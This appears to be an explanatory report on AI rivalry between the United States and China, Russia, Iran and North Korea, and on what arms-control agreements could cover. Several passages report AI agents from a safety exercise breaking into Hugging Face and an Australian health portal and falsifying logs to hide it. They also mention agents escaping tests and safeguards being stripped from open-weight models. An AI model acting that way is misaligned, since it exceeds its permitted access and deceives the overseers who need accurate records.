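# AI competition with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the prospects for arms-control and safety agreements

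## What would rival states have to agree on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as translating speech, writing computer code or recognising a vehicle in a camera image. Governments want it for their economies and armed forces. The United States and China have gone furthest in building it and regard each other as rivals. Russia, Iran and North Korea have weaker AI but use it in war, espionage and crime. An AI agreement is any commitment between states, binding or not, that limits, discloses or coordinates the development or use of AI. It can be a single sentence in a summit statement or a treaty with inspectors, and people who disagree about whether rivals can agree on AI often mean different kinds of agreement.

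### Chips, models and data centres

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model and adjust the numbers when it makes mistakes. This process is called a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, estimates that the first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

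Inference is the use of a model after it has been trained. It used to take relatively little computing power. The newest models take more because they work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Much of the recent progress has come from this added computing power during inference and from later stages of training.

Both stages need computing power, usually called compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, so the term applies to newer models as the technology advances.

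A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers use it remotely can refuse a request or close an account. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with enough chips can then run and alter it, and no government can recall the copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the benefit and the danger as inseparable, because the same files that give a poorer country its own AI also let a user remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

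A few thousand chips in a data centre should matter to a government, even though the largest developers use a hundred thousand, because they are enough to change what an existing model can do, or to run many copies of a finished one at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict training, estimates that 16 H100s, a high-end chip from the American company Nvidia, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 4,000 of them would perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a week and about 3 × 10^25 in twelve weeks (somewhat less in practice, because large clusters lose some efficiency). The same draft would forbid further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP, which the 4,000 chips would perform in about seven hours.

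Chips are also the part of AI that a government can most easily find or withhold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation with a power supply, cooling and networking. The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) adds that compute is physical, which makes it easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs. Restricting chips does not give a government complete control, however. A latecomer can cheaply acquire some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the stronger one's outputs, and developers have become better at spreading one training run over several sites.

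The term "super intelligence", or SI, also causes trouble. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used it for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence", in one word, for AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, which does not yet exist. When an American official says that SI must not act alone in war, he means any AI, including today's. The White House said that President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry referred to AI in its account of the same summit.

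### Arms control between enemies

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They wrote that a country's military relation with its potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition", in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms control, in this broad sense, is cooperation between potential enemies toward any of these goals.

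Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, wrote that rivals' common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and he suspected that two sides would understand each other better if they admitted their distrust. He gave the example of ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. He also did not think a signed agreement was essential. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then gone some time without testing nuclear weapons, with no formal agreement, and he attributed this partly to each side's expectation that the other would resume testing if it did. Rivals do not have to agree to reduce their weapons either. *The Future of Arms Control*, a short statement of the same doctrine, leaves open whether arms control reduces the level of armament.

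This older way of thinking fits AI rather well, because governments' fears about AI include events that nobody planned. Schelling's list of shared interests included avoiding false alarms, panic and loss of control. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a present-day version of the worry. If AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he says, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

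States can also use agreements of this sort to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue, often at once: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state seeking advantage wants an agreement that constrains the other side more than itself. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, says that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Given that history, their suspicion is reasonable, and American officials have the same grounds to suspect Chinese proposals.

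### Four objects of agreement

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards a stretch of road, where it picks out and strikes vehicles without anyone confirming the targets. Presidents Trump and Xi touched on the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describes an understanding that people must be involved in every military decision an SI system makes, and that no such system may act alone in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only Xi's more general remark that AI should remain under human control. The limit on acting alone depends on what counts as "major", which might not include a single drone strike on a lorry.

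AI in nuclear command involves fewer machines, but the stakes are far higher. A program might conclude from early-warning sensors that missiles are on their way and recommend a launch while a president has minutes to decide. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, the United States and China reached an accord on this. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) paraphrases it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control includes sensors, communications and planning, so a promise to keep AI out of all of it would go much further than a promise that a human makes the final decision to fire.

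The development of ever more capable models is a concern even before anyone uses them. In the spring of 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that this shared alarm had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. An agreement on development would cover the training of such models. The draft treaty of 2025, for example, sets limits in FLOP that would apply whatever the developer intended.

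Misuse by criminals, terrorists or other states starts from a model that already exists. A group that wants a biological weapon might download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and ask it for help. The United States and China share an interest in stopping such a group. They share much less interest in stopping misuse by governments, because each can regard its own hacking as intelligence work and the other's as misuse.

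Real events do not always fit one of these headings. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to conceal the intrusion by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI had not ordered an attack, so this was an accident of development, but it would have looked like misuse by the United States if the site had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

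### Five forms of commitment

States can commit to more or less under each heading. Shared principles are the smallest commitment. Two leaders can declare that humans should stay in control without any army or company having to change anything immediately.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a common threshold for alerting each other. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

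Rival states could agree to give each other advance notice of large training runs, so that each learns about a model before it exists. Daley describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation and agree not to carry out undeclared, unmonitored runs of that size. Each side could still train models as large as it liked. He calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but says it reduces surprise while development continues. Unlike a statement of principle, it would require each state to reveal something about its most valuable laboratories.

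Limits on use let states build a system but forbid some uses of it, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch. The sacrifice may look small in peacetime, but it grows in a war, when a commander who believes the system is faster has a strong reason to use it that way.

Caps or bans on development require the most from states, because each state gives up the capability itself and has to trust its own judgement that the others have done the same. The table sets the five forms against the four objects. Most of its entries illustrate what states could agree to, and Washington and Beijing's actual statements to each other fall mostly in the top two rows.

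| | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command | Ever more capable models | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared principles** | Humans take part in major military decisions | Humans decide on nuclear use | AI stays under human control | Terrorists should not obtain dangerous AI |
| **Incident warnings** | Notice that a stray drone was not an attack | Notice of a false alarm | Notice that an agent has escaped from a test | Notice of a stolen model |
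| **Advance notice of training runs** | – | – | Declaration of runs above a set number of FLOP | – |
| **Limits on use** | No strikes on people without a human order | No AI in the launch decision | No unsupervised agents on the open internet | No AI attacks on hospitals |
| **Caps or bans on development** | No building of such weapons | No building of automatic launch systems | No runs above a set number of FLOP | No publication of weights above a set capability |

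The rows run from less to more demanding, but the more demanding agreements are not always harder to verify. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Harack and colleagues think that after some years of serious work states could check rules on computation in data centres, including training, but could check rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree. A strict cap on training may therefore be easier to rely on than a mild restriction on drones. Their survey also includes more cooperative agreements, in which states share knowledge of AI risks or pool resources for a common project. The difficulty between adversaries is that one may use what it learns against the other.

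### The five states

Which states have to take part depends on what the agreement covers. The United States and China could do a good deal between themselves to control frontier training, though Daley notes that a working system would also need other countries that host the chips. A ban on autonomous weapons would be much weaker without Russia.

The United States leads in AI, and China is its only near-peer. OpenAI's runaway agents also came from the United States, including one that the Australian government says breached a health data portal in Australia. Russia, Iran and North Korea are well behind both leaders but still use AI for military and criminal purposes. The four rivals of the United States are linked by bilateral ties. China has had a treaty of alliance with North Korea since 1961, Russia signed partnership treaties with North Korea in 2024 and with Iran in 2025, and China trades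 with all three. The four have no common AI policy, and no treaty obliges them to form one. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that when Trump met Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia together in November 2026, the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details, and said they were for "the two of us", meaning him and Xi.

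## How close is China to the United States, and what does it want?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models roughly half a year behind the best American ones. China's disadvantage in chips and money is much larger. The size of the gap matters in any negotiation, because a government that is behind may see a cap on training as a way to keep it there, while one that is ahead may feel it has no time for a pause. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

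### Model capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and works out how much earlier the leading American model had reached it. Up to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four, and it reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

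Epoch AI also estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models are on average four months, or eight points on the index, behind the best closed ones. This is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The proxy is imperfect because some Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, don't release the weights of all their models.

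The lag in months also depends on how one counts it. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, which it had overtaken, or five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had yet to reach. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines, which treats both sides alike but hides sudden jumps. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 is also wide enough to include the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, though some of that error probably affects all the models in the same direction.

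In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older American ones on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seems to have been catching up in this field. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. It also doesn't claim that Chinese developers will match the jump that American models made in April 2026, when Mythos appeared.

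AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model on a broader range of subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places it level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as the best American models, but on a programming test that CAISI wrote and never published, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not, and old tests become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Both effects make the gap look smaller than it is. The results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro also vary with the subject. CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, whereas AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

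The same disagreement arose over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the price. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 real flaws in browser software, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 could still do harm, since it finished the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten.

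Claims that the gap has vanished mostly rest on a different kind of measurement, based on which answers people prefer. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a similar figure in October. Rogelberg (2026) explains that Stanford used scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which and vote for the better one. Arena's scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so a percentage lead means very little. The leading models scored around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead was about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of comparisons with the lower-rated model. These votes are good evidence of which answers people like, but much weaker evidence of whether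 a model can carry out 20 hours of skilled work, where the Chinese models still fall short.

By late November the trend no longer looked so favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag might grow to nine months as export controls and American measures against distillation took effect. Nearly all the careful estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months. All of them concern models that outsiders could test, since nobody outside the companies can compare unreleased ones.

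### Chips and money

The gap in computing power is much wider, and estimates of it differ by a factor of about three. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel that gave the United States about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of roughly 16 to one for all AI computing power. The two figures cover different sets of machines, and owners have reasons not to disclose some of them. Negotiators who wanted to limit compute would first have to agree on how much each side has.

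China makes a growing share of its own AI chips. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese companies supplied 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, with about half of that coming from Huawei. Before 2023, the American firm Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market. As of April, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's current ones in speed and memory. Huawei makes up part of the difference by wiring hundreds of chips together, which uses more electricity.

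The main obstacle is manufacturing. The finest chip patterns require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China cannot buy. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to print each fine layer in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass raises the cost and the risk of ruining the chip. SMIC and other Chinese factories nevertheless aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

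The gap in money is even wider. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 alone. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. The private figures overstate the American lead because much Chinese investment comes through state funds, including a new national venture fund of $138 billion that also covers other technologies. Labor is also cheaper in China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts salaries at Chinese AI companies at about an eighth of the American level, though lower salaries don't reduce the price of Nvidia chips.

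### How a follower keeps up with fewer chips

It may seem odd that a country with a fifth or a sixteenth of the computing power is only six months behind. Epoch's data give an example of how this happens. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores within two points of GPT-5, which is less than six months older. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. (Epoch marks the figure for GPT-5 as speculative.)

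Some of the saving comes from good engineering. Chan describes Chinese models that cost less to run because they activate only some of their parameters for each word or store each parameter in four bits. Some of the saving comes from distillation, although he does not think that copying fully explains the progress. A follower also knows from the start that the goal is achievable, and can skip many of the experiments that failed.

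A large stock of chips is useful for more than one training run, however, because a company can also use it to serve more customers, try more research ideas at once and run more agents. The American companies have been moving their computing power towards later stages of training, where there is less to copy from the open internet. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. If AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves, the side with more chips could run more of them, and a steady six-month lag might start to grow.

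A lag in months can also mislead because it depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose China stays eight index points behind. If the Americans gain two points a month, China is four months behind, but if they slow to one point a month, it is eight months behind. The lag in months is useful for judging how soon a dangerous ability will reach the other side, but chips are the better guide to what each side could do in an all-out race, which is what military planners worry about.

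Qian doubts that China can make up for its lack of chips with its other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot turn it into computing power without chips and memory. Its universities train many of the world's best AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. I find her case persuasive over a year or two, which is about as long as anyone proposes to slow down, but over ten years China could build the chip and memory factories it lacks.

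### The People's Liberation Army

Chinese military planners were interested in AI well before chatbots appeared. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) write of "intelligentized" war. They call a force "informatized" if networks connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. An intelligentized force also has machines that interpret the data, suggest decisions and carry out some of them, so it can act faster than its enemy. At the Communist Party's congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

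Contracts are better evidence than stated ambitions of what the PLA is buying. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles, especially drones. Others were for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare and training. The study estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts came from public notices, which leave out secret purchases, and they do not show whether the products worked.

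Decision-support software helps a commander understand a situation and choose between plans. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said the same work would take human planners 48 hours. Their claim is about a research system and doesn't show that any Chinese headquarters relies on such a tool.

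A Chinese state company flew 119 small drones together in 2017 and launched a swarm from a lorry in 2020, and the PLA paraded new uncrewed aircraft and vessels through Beijing in September 2025. The PLA operates remotely controlled surveillance and strike drones. It is much less clear whether it could send a large swarm into battle against an enemy jamming its radio links, and it has not fought a major war since 1979. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese experts and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust.

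The United States is pursuing much the same things. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 memorandum in which Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI and end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Chinese planners who read it would have little reason to expect American restraint.

### Is Beijing racing towards general AI?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services more productive. He said the government is not trying to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many American arguments against slowing down depend on the assumption that it is. To support his view, Chan points to the 2017 AI plan and the newer "AI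 Plus" programme, which promote the use of AI across the economy, and to heavy official support for robots. He accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, but he distinguishes the companies' hopes from the state's priorities.

In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They argue that putting AI into a city's industries and services is itself a possible route to AGI, because systems would learn from the physical and social world as well as from text. On this view, the robots that Chan cites as evidence of a different aim could be another way of pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a disputed phrase that translators can render as "artificial general intelligence" or, more modestly, as "general-purpose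 AI".

It is hard to tell from China's actions how much it wants AGI, because a government that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also promote efficient models and practical uses while it built chip factories. Chan attributes China's approach partly to these constraints and partly to policy. A better test would be how Beijing used a large new supply of chips. If it concentrated them in one or two laboratories for giant training runs, his reading would look weak.

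The public evidence favours Chan's view of what the Chinese government is doing now. It is a weaker guide to the future, because governments change their aims when a technology surprises them, and Mythos surprised both governments. Even if Chan is right, that would not make an agreement easy. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth has less reason to hurry towards AGI, but it also has less reason to accept limits on AI out of fear.

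### China's proposals for governing AI

China's published position emphasises both development and safety. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and that AI should remain under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American chip restrictions. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source software, help for poorer countries, and the UN as the main channel for cooperation. It also calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats, but includes no cap on training or system of inspection.

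In 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by the summer of 2026. They think it reflects China's ambition to create an alternative structure for AI governance. The United States has its own initiative, Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips and minerals and has 24 signatories.

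China's emphasis on access appeals to many governments. All 193 UN member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China had already sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building in 2024. The United States took part in Geneva at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. China therefore gains diplomatically from these forums whether or not they produce any restraint.

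China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The output must also respect "core socialist values", so political censorship and safety are parts of one system. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would hardly apply to an agent that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did.

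A national safety framework, which is guidance rather than law, goes further and lists misuse of AI in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. It is less clear who in Beijing would judge whether a model posed such a danger. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names seven ministries and agencies with a stake, as well as the PLA and a network of research bodies called CnAISDA, and finds no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models among them. The United States has a similar weakness, since CAISI tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Negotiators could therefore agree that dangerous models need checking even though neither delegation includes anyone with both the knowledge and the authority to do it.

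None of China's texts commits it to slowing down. After the AI incidents of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown, but El Financiero reported in October that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow. A pause by both sides would stop Chinese companies from catching up and leave the Americans with their larger stock of chips, unless the agreement gave China something in return.

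## What can Russia, Iran and North Korea do with AI?

Russia, Iran and North Korea are far from building a frontier model, but they use AI in war, espionage and theft, mostly with chips and models from other countries. Nearly all the public evidence comes from parties with an interest in the matter. Ukrainian investigators describe Russia's weapons, North Korean state media describe North Korea's, and American technology companies describe the hackers. Google can read requests sent to its own model, Gemini, but not what a hacker types into a downloaded model on his own computer. Its reports therefore mainly cover misuse of Gemini and probably understate the use of open-weight models.

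### Russia

Russia has little computing power by American or Chinese standards. The bank Sber and the search company Yandex train Russian-language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Yandex's largest supercomputer in the November 2021 Top500 list had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about eleven months to do the computation used to train China's Kimi K2.5, and more than ten years to do that used for GPT-5. Both companies have probably added chips since, but sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine made newer chips much harder to buy.

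Russia has more than four years of practice using drones in its war with Ukraine, and jamming gave both armies a reason to put AI on board. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, but a jammer can break the link in the last seconds of the flight. If software can keep the target in the camera's view, the drone can finish the attack alone. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* explains that earlier drones of this kind generally needed a pilot to confirm the target. Ukrainian investigators say the drones Russia tested around the city of Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026 did not need that confirmation.

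On 6 July one of them, a mass-produced type called the Molniya, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched the drone towards a petrol station and left its software, which could recognise objects such as propane tanks, to choose the final aim point. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

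The physical evidence is unusually good because the Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, examiners found images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The drones also had no antennas for remote control. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules. This is strong evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence of what it did on 6 July, because the drone never reached the petrol station and the investigators belong to one side in the war. People could also disagree about whether the weapon was autonomous, because humans chose the petrol station and the software chose only where to hit it.

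The evidence on other Russian weapons is more mixed. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports a Ukrainian finding that the V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. The Romanian article *Dronele rusești, echipate cu procesoare americane Nvidia*, in Adevărul, cites a preliminary analysis that a new Lancet drone might use AI to fly in a swarm. That analysis seems to rest partly on coloured circles on the drone that resemble markings on the V2U.

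| Weapon | What Ukrainian investigators found | What remains a claim or an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin, terrain images, target categories, no control antennas | That it chose its own aim point on 6 July |
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board | How often it attacks without human approval |
| MS001, an upgraded Shahed drone | Jetson Orin | How well it recognises objects in combat |
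| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin made in March 2025 | That AI guides the missile |
| New Lancet drone | Coloured markings | That it flies in swarms and picks targets alone |

The cheapest Jetson Orin costs $249, and American export controls on data-centre chips do not cover it. A developer can train a program to recognise a category such as "military truck" from thousands of images, which takes far less computing power than training a chatbot. A limit on frontier training runs would therefore not affect these weapons.

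Ukraine has been doing the same. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the New York Times that Kyiv had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Autonomous weapons can get around jamming, so neither army has much reason to give them up while the war lasts. This helps explain why Russia has resisted a treaty at the talks in Geneva.

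Russian hackers have mostly used AI to disguise or speed up familiar kinds of attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless code, generated by a language model, to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, contained 32 irrelevant checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. In November 2025 Google had described a more unusual program from APT28, a group that works for Russian military intelligence. While running on Ukrainian computers, the program used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to generate commands, which it then executed.

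A pro-Russian propaganda campaign called Operation Overload appears to have cloned the voices of real journalists. It added false commentary to the end of genuine news videos.

In November 2026, Google announced that its analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, connected to several AI models. Without human involvement, it compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack on that flaw and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that some comments in its settings were in Russian and that its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Many criminals write Russian, so the comments do not implicate the Russian state, though they could easily lead someone to blame it. The discovery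 also shows how fast the methods are changing. Only two months earlier, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

### Iran

Iran has no language model that competes internationally, and sanctions restrict its access to chips. In March 2025 its government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, built with help from researchers at Sharif University in Tehran. Iranian hackers, however, seem to prefer American models.

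APT42, which probably belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, is the group that appears most often in Google's reports. It specialises in winning a target's trust by email and then stealing passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the group used AI models to look for official email addresses. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had also experimented with a tool that turned plain-language questions into database queries for extracting personal information. By September 2026, according to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli account of Google's findings, the group was using models to develop attack tools and to try to work out how to bypass software licences.

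Iranian propagandists have become better at prompting AI models. They ask a language model to write a detailed prompt for an image generator, specifying the studio lighting, camera angle and skin texture, so that an invented person on social media looks real. They also tell models to answer as an energy analyst or an expert in psychological warfare. It is much less clear whether this persuades anyone. In May Google wrote that it had not found in circulation the material that propagandists requested from Gemini, and that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough.

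Iran's largest known effect on AI came from ordinary weapons. After American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026) reports Amazon's statement of 3 March that drones had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banks, payments and phone services. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reports that the drone in Bahrain struck near the building, while those in the Emirates hit directly. Data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

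A later, larger claim is less certain. In July, the Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). They called the strike retaliation for an American attack on the site of a nuclear power plant. Bahrain's authorities had not responded when Daily Pakistan covered the claim, and the Guards have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

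A drone does not need AI on board to hit a data centre, because it can fly to fixed coordinates. Iran could therefore threaten billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment without being able to build any of it. Gulf governments, which want to host large AI data centres, now have to include air defence in the cost.

### North Korea

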